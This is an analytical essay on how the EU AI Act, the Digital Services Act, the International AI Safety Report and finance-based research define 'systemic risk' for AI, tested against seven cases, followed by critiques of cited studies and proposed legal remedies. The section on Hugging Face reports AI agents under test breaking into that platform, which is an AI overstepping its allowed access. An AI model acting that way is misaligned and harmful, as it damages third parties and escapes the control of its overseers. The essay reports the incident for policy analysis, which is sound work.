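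Researchers would need to repeat the tests, because open-weight models improve and defenders adapt. If they reran the cybersecurity tests a year later with the same model against up-to-date software, they could see whether the danger from a fixed set of capabilities falls. If it does not, there is little reason to relax the duties attached to a model when a better model appears.

Tests of this kind suit weapons and hacking better than discrimination or sexualised images, where the harm depends heavily on how people use a model. For those harms, regulators need data on how much people use each model, and records of actual incidents that identify the model involved and how it ranked at the time. Suppose the newest models account for 20 percent of all use and 60 percent of serious incidents. They would then be involved in six times as many serious incidents per use as the rest, but a law that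 covered only them would miss 40 percent of the incidents.

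## Seven cases judged by each definition

The definitions of systemic risk also differ on where the risk lies. The AI Act locates it in the model, the International AI Safety Report in the widespread use of AI, and finance-inspired research in the connections between users.

We can find the source of a risk by asking what would remove it. If a model cannot explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it cannot help a terrorist do so, however many people use it. Making a translation model more reliable does not help translators who have lost work to it, but slower adoption would. An outage at a shared supplier does little harm if every hospital has staff who can sort patients by hand, even if the model and the number of users stay the same.

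The table applies the three meanings and the Digital Services Act's list of harms to seven cases. "Disputed" means experts disagree or the wording supports both answers. The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to very large platforms and search engines, so "yes" in its column means those duties would cover the harm if it came from such a service. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, not court rulings.

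| Case | AI Act | Widespread deployment | Contagion, as in finance | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model helps make a biological weapon | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Fewer entry-level jobs | Disputed | Yes | No | No |
| One hiring model rejects the same people at many employers | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| An outage at a model provider on which many banks and hospitals depend | No | Yes | Yes | No |
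| Fabricated information at scale | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Energy and water use | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| AI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Yes | No | Disputed | No |

### A biological weapon

AI help in developing a biological weapon fits the AI Act's definition well. It is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess, a list that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor". There is also some evidence that the danger grows with capability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not prove that the models would help, though, and Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how far practical obstacles still hold attackers back.

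The outcome under the Act also depends on whether the model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model whose release could make biological weapons easier to develop. Restricting who can use the model would be a typical precaution, but the Act could require this only if ESM3 were in the systemic-risk category, which does not seem possible under the current rules. The paper attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and the narrow reading of it in the Commission's guidelines.

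The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) counts models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to many tasks. It therefore covers some biology models that EU law may not cover, although it classifies their use in weapons as malicious use, not systemic risk.

Whether a biological attack counts as a systemic risk in the financial sense depends on the weapon. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an anthrax attack would mainly harm the people exposed to it. A contagious virus could overwhelm hospitals in one region after another, which looks much more like a cascade. But the virus, not the AI, would spread the harm, and the same epidemic could start without AI.

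The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks includes those to public security and public health. According to Business Standard, OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT for risks to public security, among other risks. If ChatGPT's search function helped someone find and combine the instructions for a weapon, the harm would fit the list.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During testing in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. The agents' ability to hack mattered far more than their number of customers.

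This is why the AI Act covers the case and the deployment meaning does not. Article 55(1)(b), quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), applies to systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. A developer's own tests can therefore create a risk that the developer has to assess. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and it covers model versions with few or no safeguards. Testers often need such versions to find out what a model can do.

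This event fits the Act's value-chain condition less well. But the condition applies to the risk rather than to this one event, and other companies' products may run on models with the same abilities.

The International AI Safety Report would probably treat the break-in as a malfunction. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents act autonomously, so people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm. They reserve "loss of control" for cases where nobody has a clear way to regain control.

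A bank supervisor might see nothing systemic here, because one break-in does not bring down a system. But Hugging Face is a hub, so an attacker who secretly altered a popular model there could reach every developer who downloaded it, and then those developers' customers. Hacker and colleagues also count coordinated failures among many autonomous agents as systemic risk. On either view, the incident revealed a risk that is more systemic than the incident itself. The Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk hardly apply, because the agents did not do their damage through a very large platform or search engine.

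### Fewer entry-level jobs

The loss of entry-level jobs is a standard example of the deployment meaning, and some evidence of it already exists in occupations such as writing. It does not fit the financial meaning, since employers can hire fewer beginners for years without anything breaking down. It would fit only if the losses came suddenly, for instance if so many people defaulted on loans at once that banks failed.

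Job losses easily meet the AI Act's condition of a significant impact on the Union market, which is harder to meet for many other harms. The Code's examples also include economic security. It is again harder to establish that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If an older model could do 20 percent of a junior analyst's tasks and the newest could do 60 percent, the newest would pose a much greater risk to such jobs. But if most of the losses came from employers slowly adopting models that had existed for years, the risk would not be specific to the newest ones.

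The Digital Services Act requires providers to make their risk assessments "specific to their services", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A law firm's decision to stop hiring trainees because it has bought an AI tool has little to do with how a social network or search engine works.

### An outage at a model provider

Suppose a provider's servers fail for a day, and many banks and hospitals lose access to a model they rely on. Finance-inspired research best describes this kind of failure, which arises from a shared exposure. The failure also fits the deployment meaning, because the outage would do little harm if few organisations used the model. The International AI Safety Report dropped its section on such failures in 2026, but its definitions do not exclude them.

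The AI Act's definition does not fit, because a server failure does not depend on what the model can do. An old, mediocre model on the same servers would go down too. Recital 110 mentions "disruptions of critical sectors", but a recital cannot replace the conditions in Article 3(65).

The Code's incident-reporting rules do not close the gap. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Most outages end within hours or days, so the disruption would rarely be irreversible, even if a patient died because of it. Signatories have ten days to report a death, but only if they establish or suspect that their model led to it.

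The answer changes if the servers keep running but a faulty update makes the model give bad advice. The fault is then in the model, and the provider might have to treat it as a systemic risk if it is specific to advanced capabilities. This could be worse for the hospitals than an outage, because staff notice at once when a tool stops working but may follow wrong advice for weeks.

### Discrimination at scale

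Hacker and colleagues apply the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and their own framework to three contested harms. The first is discrimination at scale, in which an algorithm that reaches many people at once systematically treats some of them worse because of characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. They conclude that it is a systemic risk under both laws and their own framework.

The Digital Services Act is the easiest of these to apply, because Article 34(1)(b) refers to the right to non-discrimination. A very large platform whose algorithm keeps hiding job offers from women would have to assess that risk. But if employers buy a hiring model directly, no platform is involved and the Act creates no duty, even if the model rejects the same women.

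Under the AI Act, the argument depends on whether discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence they cite is mixed. Besides the studies of implicit and explicit bias, they cite Jeong and colleagues, who found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context and that larger models are not necessarily fairer. This is a reason not to rely on progress to solve the problem, but it does not show that the newest models are more biased. Another argument, that larger training datasets contain more of society's prejudices, is plausible, but developers can filter the data or correct the model afterwards.

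Their case therefore depends mainly on the claim that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. Suppose an older hiring model wrongly rejects 6 percent of qualified applicants from a minority and screens 100,000 of them a year. A newer model wrongly rejects 5 percent but screens 400,000. The number of people harmed rises from 6,000 to 20,000 a year, although the newer model is fairer. All of the increase comes from wider use, so the argument better supports calling discrimination systemic in the deployment sense.

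The condition would exclude very little if a harm counted as specific to high-impact capabilities whenever those capabilities caused it indirectly, by leading people to adopt the model. The harm here would count if employers chose the newer model because it was more capable. But even a server failure would count, since hospitals also come to depend on a model because it is capable.

Hacker and colleagues are more convincing about the Union market, because biased hiring and credit scoring violate people's rights and also have economic effects.

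They also say that the Code supports their conclusion, which is only partly right, because signatories can still decide that bias in their models creates no systemic risk. The Code's reporting rules support it better, because they give a signatory 15 days to report a serious incident in which its model led to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A signatory may therefore have to report discrimination that it was not required to assess in advance.

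A hiring model may also be a specialised product rather than a general-purpose model, and then it cannot be in the systemic-risk category. The Act's high-risk rules would still cover it once they start to apply.

The case is unclear under the other two meanings. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 edition classified bias as a malfunction, but an applicant is rejected by every employer rather than just one because the model is widely used. In the financial sense, the employers share an exposure, but research on algorithmic monoculture suggests that the labour market as a whole would keep working. The case is more clearly a systemic risk under Hacker and colleagues' own framework, which counts collective and irreversible harm. Correcting the model would not, for example, restore the years of experience a rejected applicant missed.

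### Fabricated information

Language models sometimes state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. ChatGPT, for example, falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. This was a grave wrong to him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call such cases systemic if they remained exceptional. They do call hallucination systemic when false statements become so common that people lose trust in sources of information, including evidence in court.

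The Digital Services Act covers this harm because false information about candidates or voting affects elections, and false statements about individuals affect their fundamental rights. ChatGPT is the first chatbot the Commission has designated under these rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

The AI Act's definition fits less well, because better models generally make fewer errors. Hacker and colleagues illustrate this with error rates from models several generations old, which are weak evidence of how often current models are wrong. Bengio and colleagues' more useful assessment, from February 2026, found that leading systems still fabricated information, and that available techniques could reduce failures but not to the level many high-stakes uses require. Errors are therefore still a problem, but they are hardly specific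 to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to covering them under the Act, which depends mainly on the argument that a better model may be more convincing when it is wrong.

A system can produce as many errors as before, even at a lower error rate, if people use it more. OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. If each asked 20 factual questions a month and 1 percent of the answers were false, they would receive about 32 million false answers a month. Halving the error rate would cut this to about 16 million, but if use then doubled, the total would return to 32 million. The number of people who see an error matters a great deal under the Digital Services Act, while the AI Act's definition also requires a link to advanced capabilities.

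It also matters whether people receive the same false answer. Suppose a million voters ask a chatbot when the polls close. If the chatbot makes a separate mistake in 1 percent of conversations, about 10,000 people get a wrong time. If there is instead a 1 percent chance that the model has learned one wrong time and gives it to everyone, the expected number is still 10,000, but in the bad case all million are misled. The second case is like the ten hospitals with one shared tool, and it is much closer to the financial meaning. A gradual loss of trust fits that meaning less well, because it is hard to say when a society's supply of information has broken down.

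Bengio and colleagues classify fabricated information as a malfunction. The deployment meaning could also cover it, because the damage to public trust would come from millions of people using the same systems.

The AI Act's ordinary risk-management rules apply to fabricated information from high-risk AI systems, but many chatbots are not high-risk, as Hacker and colleagues point out. A popular chatbot that cannot search the web and is not part of a large platform could therefore fall outside both those rules and the Digital Services Act's extra duties. The main remaining option would then be the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, which fit fabricated information worse than any other harm.

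### Energy and water

Hacker and colleagues argue that environmental harm is a systemic risk under the AI Act because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. This is especially true of "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. Bengio and colleagues confirm that developers have recently improved models by letting them use more computing power for each answer.

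The Act gives this argument some support. It uses training compute as a sign of high-impact capabilities, and models above the compute threshold will usually have taken a lot of electricity to train. The Act also lists environmental protection among its aims in Article 1(1), according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). Hacker and colleagues cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on how climate change harms the economy, which helps to show that the market condition is met.

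But energy use is an input to advanced capabilities, not a result of them. If new chips halved the electricity a model needed, the harm would fall by half while the model could still do the same things. With a biological weapon, by contrast, the capability itself is dangerous.

Total consumption also depends on use. If an advanced model needs ten units of energy per answer and gives 10 million answers a day, it uses 100 million units a day. A small model that needs one unit per answer but gives 500 million answers a day uses five times as much. Energy use also fits the value-chain condition poorly, because products built on a model add to the demand for electricity, but the damage happens at power stations and data centres and does not pass down to the products.

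The Code names the environment among its examples and gives signatories 15 days to report serious environmental harm. This works for an accident, but the reports must also give an incident's start and end dates, which makes little sense for emissions that build up over years.

Environmental harm is not on the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues follow legal scholars who argue that it belongs there, because climate change damages health and people need a habitable planet to enjoy any of their rights. They would include the electricity platforms use and content that encourages wasteful behaviour. The link to health is real, but the argument could justify including almost any large harm, since most eventually affect health or rights.

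The International AI Safety Report no longer covers environmental damage, although one of the two definitions in its 2026 edition still seems to fit.

Under the financial definition, the answer depends on which system is at risk. If a group of data centres overloaded a regional power grid, one failure could quickly lead to others. Slow growth in emissions doesn't set off a rapid chain of failures like this. Hacker and colleagues still see a systemic risk because carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the effects reinforce each other. For example, a hotter climate increases the need for cooling, which uses more energy. AI is only one of many causes of that process, so calling it a systemic risk *of AI* requires an estimate of how much AI adds.

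### Where the definitions agree

None of the seven cases is clearly a systemic risk under all four definitions. The biological weapon counts under the two EU laws but not under the deployment meaning, while the outage counts under the deployment and financial meanings but under neither law. Two people using different definitions could therefore each have a well-founded list of systemic risks that includes one of these dangers but not the other.

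For four of the seven cases, only one definition clearly applies. The loss of entry-level jobs counts only in the deployment sense, and the Hugging Face break-in counts only under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act's definition is the only one that clearly covers the hiring model and fabricated information, and it does so only if the harm comes through a very large service.

Hacker and colleagues chose to examine three harms, which are the hiring model, fabricated information and energy use. No definition clearly excludes any of them, yet all three are missing from the Code's compulsory list. This gives some support to their complaint that the Code neglects such harms. It doesn't show how serious the harms are, and a single biological attack could kill more people than all the other cases together.

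Most of the disputed answers in the contagion column arise because it is unclear which system is supposed to fail. Under the AI Act, they arise mainly from the words "specific to". More evidence about how harms change with capability could settle some of the AI Act disputes, but evidence can't settle the contagion disputes until people choose what they mean by the system.

### Who would have to act

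Each answer also makes a different party responsible. If a biological weapon or a break-in by agents is a systemic risk of the model, the developer is responsible. This makes sense because the developer can remove a dangerous ability, restrict access or run its tests on a better-isolated network. In the Hugging Face case, there was no deploying firm that could have done this instead.

If lost jobs are a systemic risk of widespread use, governments and employers would do most of the work of addressing it. A government can pay for retraining, and an employer can keep hiring beginners so that it has experienced staff later. The developer can supply data on how people use its model, but it does not decide how many trainees a law firm takes on.

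For an outage, the deploying firms and their sector supervisors matter most. A hospital can prepare its own staff, but it cannot tell how many other hospitals depend on the same provider, so a health authority has to collect that information.

The hiring model is a harder case because each employer sees only its own rejections. The developer can test the model for bias but may not know what happened to the same applicant at other employers. An authority with records from many employers could find out, but hiring has no close equivalent of a bank supervisor. To treat the problem as a common exposure, a government would first have to give some authority the task of comparing those records.

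For fabricated information, the Digital Services Act puts the duty on the company that runs the service. OpenAI both develops and runs ChatGPT, so it can change the model and the way the search function presents sources. A search engine that uses another company's model can add warnings or stop answering certain questions, but it may need the developer's help to correct the underlying error.

No one is clearly responsible for energy and water use under any of the definitions. Whether or not the harm is called systemic, developers can make their models more efficient, and governments and utilities decide where data centres may connect to the grid and how much water they may take.

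Because a server failure is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, a provider can meet its duties under Article 55 without planning for one. A hospital that read the provider's published summary of its systemic-risk assessment might learn a lot about biological weapons without finding out how long the service could be down.

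## Errors that follow from mixing the meanings, and proposed remedies

A hospital might mistake a provider's systemic-risk assessment for a promise that the service will stay online. That case is hypothetical, but researchers and lawyers have made comparable mistakes in print. Critics of the AI Act predict more of them, though so far they have offered more argument than evidence.

### A list that is wider than the law

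In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) set out to list the systemic risks that academics had described. They adopted the AI Act's definition and quoted it in full, but then summarised it as "large-scale societal risks", which leaves out the condition that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Uuk and colleagues followed the summary in their search. They searched three databases for documents that mentioned artificial intelligence together with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "existential harm", "structural risk" or "societal impact". None of the phrases concerned capabilities, and a paper about any kind of AI could qualify. The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers screened the titles and abstracts, and 86 documents remained after further checks. Uuk and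 colleagues read these quickly and identified 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them.

Some categories, such as loss of control and weapons, closely match the Act. Others are hard to turn into a duty for providers. The "governance" category, for example, is the risk that AI changes too fast for authorities to oversee it, which no test of a model could measure. The sources of risk include advertising-driven business models and the outsourcing of data labelling to low-income countries. They also include algorithmic monoculture and dependence on a few providers, which belong to the financial meaning of systemic risk.

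This breadth is useful in a map of the literature, which is all the taxonomy is meant to be. Uuk and colleagues describe what academics wrote without judging whether the risks are plausible. It would be a mistake to conclude that providers must assess a risk under the AI Act just because it is on the list. Uuk and colleagues made this mistake easier to make by presenting their work as a contribution to the guidance that the Act required.

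To use the list for that purpose, someone would have to check each entry against the conditions in Article 3(65). That takes time, and lawyers who read "specific to" differently would keep different entries. Calling the list a taxonomy of large-scale societal risks would take less work, although lawmakers might then pay less attention to it.

The meaning can shift further when someone cites such a list, as Carey does. He calls it a "taxonomy of systemic risk in the AI Act" and says that systemic risk has thirteen potential causes and fifty supporting factors. But the thirteen categories are mostly kinds of harm, and they come from academic papers, not from the Act. For instance, discrimination is one of the thirteen categories, and biased training data, which can produce it, is one of the fifty sources. Carey's main argument doesn't depend on this description, but it could lead a reader to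 believe that the law recognises thirteen causes of systemic risk.

Readers also can't tell which meaning a paper uses from its author's name. Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote both the taxonomy, which adopts the Act's definition, and the paper with Hacker and Edwards, which criticises that definition.

### A survey about four risks

A companion study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), reports a survey of experts on which safety measures would work. Of the 303 people approached, 76 answered. The survey listed 27 measures providers could take, chosen from the literature and refined at a workshop. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks mentioned in the AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety (including chemical,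 biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias. Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

| Measure | Share of experts who agreed it would be effective, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit before release | 62–87% |
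| Outside review of how the company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put independent audits among their ten. At least 91 percent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

The survey collected the experts' opinions on how well the measures would work if the law required all of them, companies carried them out properly and a capable authority supervised the companies. People from industry made up 17 percent of those approached but only 8 percent of those who answered, so the results may omit practical difficulties that companies would have raised.

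The experts' answers support conclusions about systemic risk only in the AI Act's sense, because the experts read an overview based on the Act's definition and answered questions about models above its compute threshold. Yet the executive summary opens by including effects on the labour market and the environment among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, although the survey had no questions about either. A reader could easily conclude that experts expect audits to reduce job losses. In the earlier example, an audit would find the translation model accurate and safe, but the translators would still lose work.

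The survey is also a poor guide to systemic risk in the financial sense, although one of its four risks is the disruption of critical sectors. None of the 27 measures would make hospitals choose different suppliers or keep their staff able to work without an AI tool. The closest are releasing a model in stages and prohibiting high-stakes uses. The experts had no chance to compare audits with backup plans, so high ratings for audits don't mean that audits would work better.

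The survey's summary of the experts' comments seems to use the term in two ways. Some experts thought audits alone might not be enough for "complex, long-term, or systemic risks". All four risks in the survey met its definition of systemic risk, so "systemic" probably meant something else here, perhaps harm that builds up across society.

The survey asked about each risk by name, and anyone who cites it can avoid most of the confusion by doing the same. They can write, for example, that experts expect audits to reduce discrimination or the danger from weapons. Naming each risk is less convenient than reporting one finding about "systemic risks", and it makes the questionnaire longer. Rating 27 measures against four risks already takes 108 ratings, and adding job losses and outages would bring the total to 162. The researchers would also need to add measures for employers and hospitals, and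 to recruit labour economists and bank supervisors.

### Sixteen jurisdictions or two

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier model developer but still influence how others use and regulate AI, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. One of the study's questions was whether each jurisdiction directs anyone to assess systemic risk.

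Many of these legal systems have no definition like the AI Act's, so Schwab and colleagues built a test from two other definitions. The Bank for International Settlements' definition concerns disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. The OECD defines a serious AI hazard as an event or situation that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, such as a death, a grave violation of human rights or serious harm to the environment. A rule passes the test if the risk it addresses could reach either level of severity and is assessed for a whole system, sector or society rather than for a single decision or product.

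Accepting either level makes the test much wider than one a banker would use. A duty to examine whether AI could cause serious discrimination across public services can pass the test, even if those services would keep running. The test also doesn't require the risk to come from the most advanced models. Schwab and colleagues set the bar below the EU's because their framework draws partly on EU law and could otherwise have favoured the EU.

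The number of jurisdictions that count depends heavily on the test:

| What a jurisdiction needs in order to count | Number out of twenty |
|---|---|
| Any provision that passes the test, including guidance and draft laws | 16 |
| Such a provision in binding law | 4 |
| A binding duty on model developers across the economy | 2 |
| A duty that depends on a property of the model itself | 2 |

The second and third rows show that few of the rules are binding and few apply to developers. The last row shows the effect of the definition. Only the EU and South Korea base a duty on the model's characteristics, which is the central idea of the AI Act's approach. South Korea matches that approach only partly, because its law names no catastrophic risks such as weapons or loss of control.

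Brazil is one of the four jurisdictions with binding law. One of its rules requires courts to assess the AI they adopt, and another covers people who distribute synthetic election material. Neither applies to model developers. A company that heard that Brazil and the EU both regulate systemic risk might wrongly expect similar duties in both places.

The count of sixteen is also a poor measure of protection against failures that spread. Somebody has to compare many institutions to notice that they all depend on the same model, but fewer than a quarter of the provisions require the assessor to share the result with a named authority. Schwab and colleagues point out that the lack of such a requirement matters less where an authority does the assessment itself. But where companies do it, ten banks could each examine the same flawed model without anyone combining their findings.

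A broad test is well justified, because a study that used only the AI Act's meaning would have found two jurisdictions and missed what the other eighteen do. Schwab and colleagues also explain their test, so the main danger is that others will quote the total without the definition behind it. Reporting the count under several definitions would help, but researchers would have to code each provision more than once, and the result would be several numbers instead of a single memorable one.

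### The AI Act as a cost-benefit test

A week after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, Stout (2024), in *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, compared its definition of systemic risk to the "Hand formula" from American negligence law. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

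A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million, so the company may leave the safeguard out. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is $5 million and leaving it out is negligent.

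Stout is right that the definition doesn't require cascading failures, and the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. But nothing in Article 3(65) corresponds to B, the cost of a safeguard. That cost may affect what a provider does about a risk, but not whether the risk is systemic. A company that took the comparison literally might argue that its model should leave the category because making it safer would cost too much, but the Act provides no basis for that argument.

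Stout acknowledges some of these limits. He notes that courts apply the formula to one party's conduct in one situation, whereas the Act covers a whole category in advance, and providers are expected to act before any harm occurs. However, he describes the category as one of AI systems, although the Act applies it to models. This documented mix-up matters because a product's builder and a model's provider have different duties.

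The formula can also hide whether failures happen together, which is the difference that matters most in finance. The ten hospitals in the earlier example could expect 0.1 failures a day whether or not they shared a tool, so if each failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a day either way. The shared tool looks worse only if L also includes the extra harm when all ten fail together and patients have nowhere to go. A cost-benefit test can therefore account for contagion, but only after someone works out how the failures combine.

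The remedy is to decide whether a model belongs in the category before asking which safeguards are worth their cost. This has a drawback for companies, because a classification test that ignores those costs does less to restrain regulators. Stout worries that regulators could use the category to intervene without evidence of real harm.

### Who watches financial stability?

The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" from finance, but some critics argue that the Act leaves out the financial instability that AI may cause. Hacker and colleagues cite Keller and colleagues and Kutterer, who find that the Act's concepts of risk mostly concern individual firms or sectors rather than the stability of a whole system.

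Credit scoring, for example, is on the Act's high-risk list, so each lender's system will have to meet certain standards once those rules apply. Ten lenders could all meet them with products built on the same model. If that model underestimated how many borrowers default in a recession, all ten would lose money at once. The model's provider might not assess this risk either, because an older model could make the same error, so the risk would not be specific to advanced capabilities.

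Critics have reason to fear that officials will see "systemic risk" in the Act and assume that somebody is watching for such losses. There is little sign that financial authorities have made this mistake. The Bank of England and advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board have studied the problem themselves. The gap in the Act is also only partial, since Recital 110 mentions economic security and disruption of critical sectors. If trading agents caused a crash through abilities that only the newest models had, the risk could well meet the Act's definition.

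Legislators could give the AI Office an explicit duty to consider financial stability, but it lacks bank supervisors' knowledge of who owes what to whom. They could instead leave the matter to the supervisors, who have limited power over the companies that develop models. The AI Office and the supervisors could also share information, so that the Office reports a serious flaw in a model and supervisors check which banks depend on it. This would require banks to keep records of the models they use and the authorities to protect commercial secrets.

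Financial supervisors have fairly explicit mandates and indicators for systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues also report Palumbo's worry that the EU's digital laws give officials similar discretion with less democratic legitimacy. If he is right, officials who use the familiar term may receive trust that financial supervisors earned with methods the AI Act lacks.

### Duties on the model, harm from the product

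Carey argues that a model creates the potential for systemic risk but causes harm only through a product, because it can do nothing until someone builds it into one. Yet a company that builds a general chatbot on one of the most advanced models may have little more than transparency duties, because the chatbot has no high-risk use. Carey warns that unless legislators close this gap, companies could avoid oversight by offering powerful models through products that officially pose minimal risk.

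Kierans and colleagues expect the Act's separate definitions of high-risk and systemic-risk AI to influence how EU courts approach liability. If so, confusing the two categories could affect who pays for damage as well as who must meet the Act's documentation requirements.

Carey goes too far when he says that any system built on a model with systemic risk carries that risk. Suppose a hospital tool can answer only "urgent", "soon" or "routine". It can pass on the model's poor judgement about chest pain, but not instructions for a weapon, even if the model could produce them. What a product inherits depends on the particular risk and on what the product can output, so neither label tells us whether the product is safe.

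The most direct remedy would be to give more duties to companies that build on or retrain these models. Carey warns that small firms might bear a disproportionate burden and that the work of finding risks would be scattered among many companies. If 2,000 firms each spent two weeks assessing the same model, they would do about 77 years of work in total, much of it on the same questions. A narrower rule could cover only products that weaken the model's safeguards or reach very many people. It would cost less, but legislators would have to set and defend another threshold.

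### Separating the risk from the models covered

Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Act should define systemic risk in one place and state separately which models are subject to the duties in Article 55. The definition would describe serious harm that can spread at scale, whatever model it comes from. The rule on coverage could use training compute, benchmark results, the release date or the size of the company. They accept that such limits can spare small firms, make it clear to companies whether the duties apply to them, and focus enforcement on the most likely sources of harm.

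With this change, legislators could exempt a model without implying that it is harmless. An older image model that people use to make sexualised pictures would count as a source of systemic risk, even if its provider had no duties under Article 55. If the harm grew, legislators could extend those duties to more providers and keep the same definition. Researchers could study systemic risk from older models without seeming to contradict the law.

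The proposal would remove the link to advanced capabilities, so providers already under Article 55 would have to assess more risks, such as discrimination and invented facts. Hacker and colleagues want this, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice asked the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to frontier capabilities. Every extra risk takes up testers' time, and a company with a fixed testing budget might spend less on testing for weapons or hacking risks. Legislators could avoid this by also limiting which risks a covered provider must assess, but they would then need a third rule.

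Hacker and colleagues would also remove the requirement of a significant impact on the Union market. They think the Act's list of harms and the other conditions are enough of a filter. A provider that admitted serious damage to people's rights could then no longer argue that the risk isn't systemic because the damage doesn't affect the market.

Deleting the market clause, as proposed, would also remove the word "significant". If legislators changed nothing else, even small negative effects on health or rights might count as systemic risks, as long as they could spread at scale. Requiring "significant negative effects" on the listed interests would keep a minimum level of harm without referring to the market.

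Both changes would require a new law. As an interim step, Hacker and colleagues suggest guidelines or a new recital explaining that market impact includes effects on fundamental rights. The Commission could issue guidelines fairly quickly, but the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. A recital would carry more weight, but it would also need new legislation, and legislators could then amend the definition instead.

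For products that combine a model and a platform, Hacker and colleagues recommend a "reciprocal risk analysis", in which the company would examine how AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which new risks come from combining them. They argue, for example, that Microsoft cannot assess the chatbot in its Bing search engine by testing the model alone, because the search engine's reach can turn a model's error into a problem for society. The analysis would add paperwork, and some critics they cite already fear that overlapping laws will produce duplicate or conflicting assessments. A joint analysis would reduce that burden only if the authorities accepted it in place of separate assessments.

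### Using another word

California avoided the term "systemic risk" in its Senate Bill 53 of 2025. According to Schwab and colleagues, the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". They cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found no direct counterpart to either category in the AI Act. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 used "critical harm" as the corresponding term.

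California's term, "catastrophic", has two advantages: it makes clear that the harm is very large, and it doesn't suggest that failures must spread from one organisation to another. The law also defines a frontier model separately from the risk, much as Hacker and colleagues want in Europe. But its coverage is narrower than the EU's. Llama 3 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

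The new word fits a biological attack much better than it fits discrimination or the slow loss of entry-level jobs, so a legislator who adopted it would need other rules for those two harms. Gomez and colleagues also found gaps in incident reporting, including no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. A faulty model could injure 100 patients, two in each of fifty hospitals, without any hospital having had a reportable incident. A company that works in both California and the EU also has to learn two sets of terms and keep two sets of records.

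Researchers can change their wording at once, but a change would be harder in the EU because the term appears throughout the Act, the Code and the guidelines. Researchers who mean harm from widespread use could write "societal risks", as the 2025 glossary of the International AI Safety Report nearly does. Those who mean failures that spread or coincide could write "cascade" or "common exposure". Both groups would lose some of the attention that "systemic risk" attracts, which may be one reason so many people use the term.

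### Saying which meaning applies

The International AI Safety Report keeps the term but notes that the AI Act uses it differently. Any author can add such a note in one sentence, without waiting for legislators, and established fields can keep their own vocabulary.

A useful note on "systemic risk" would state which harms count, which models they can come from, and whether the harm has to spread. The Report's 2026 footnote describes the Act's meaning as risks of large-scale harm but omits the link to advanced capabilities. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues states that its usage differs from that in finance, but not that it is also wider than the Act's. Carey then attributed the taxonomy's list to the Act. The taxonomy's note might read: "We include large-scale harm to society from any kind of AI, whether or not it spreads."

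Such a note helps only people who read it. Others may quote the total of sixteen jurisdictions or the expert survey's ratings without the definitions behind them. Authors can make this less likely by stating the meaning in the result itself, though this makes the sentence longer. For example, they can write that two of twenty jurisdictions tie duties to a property of the model.

### Leaving the term open

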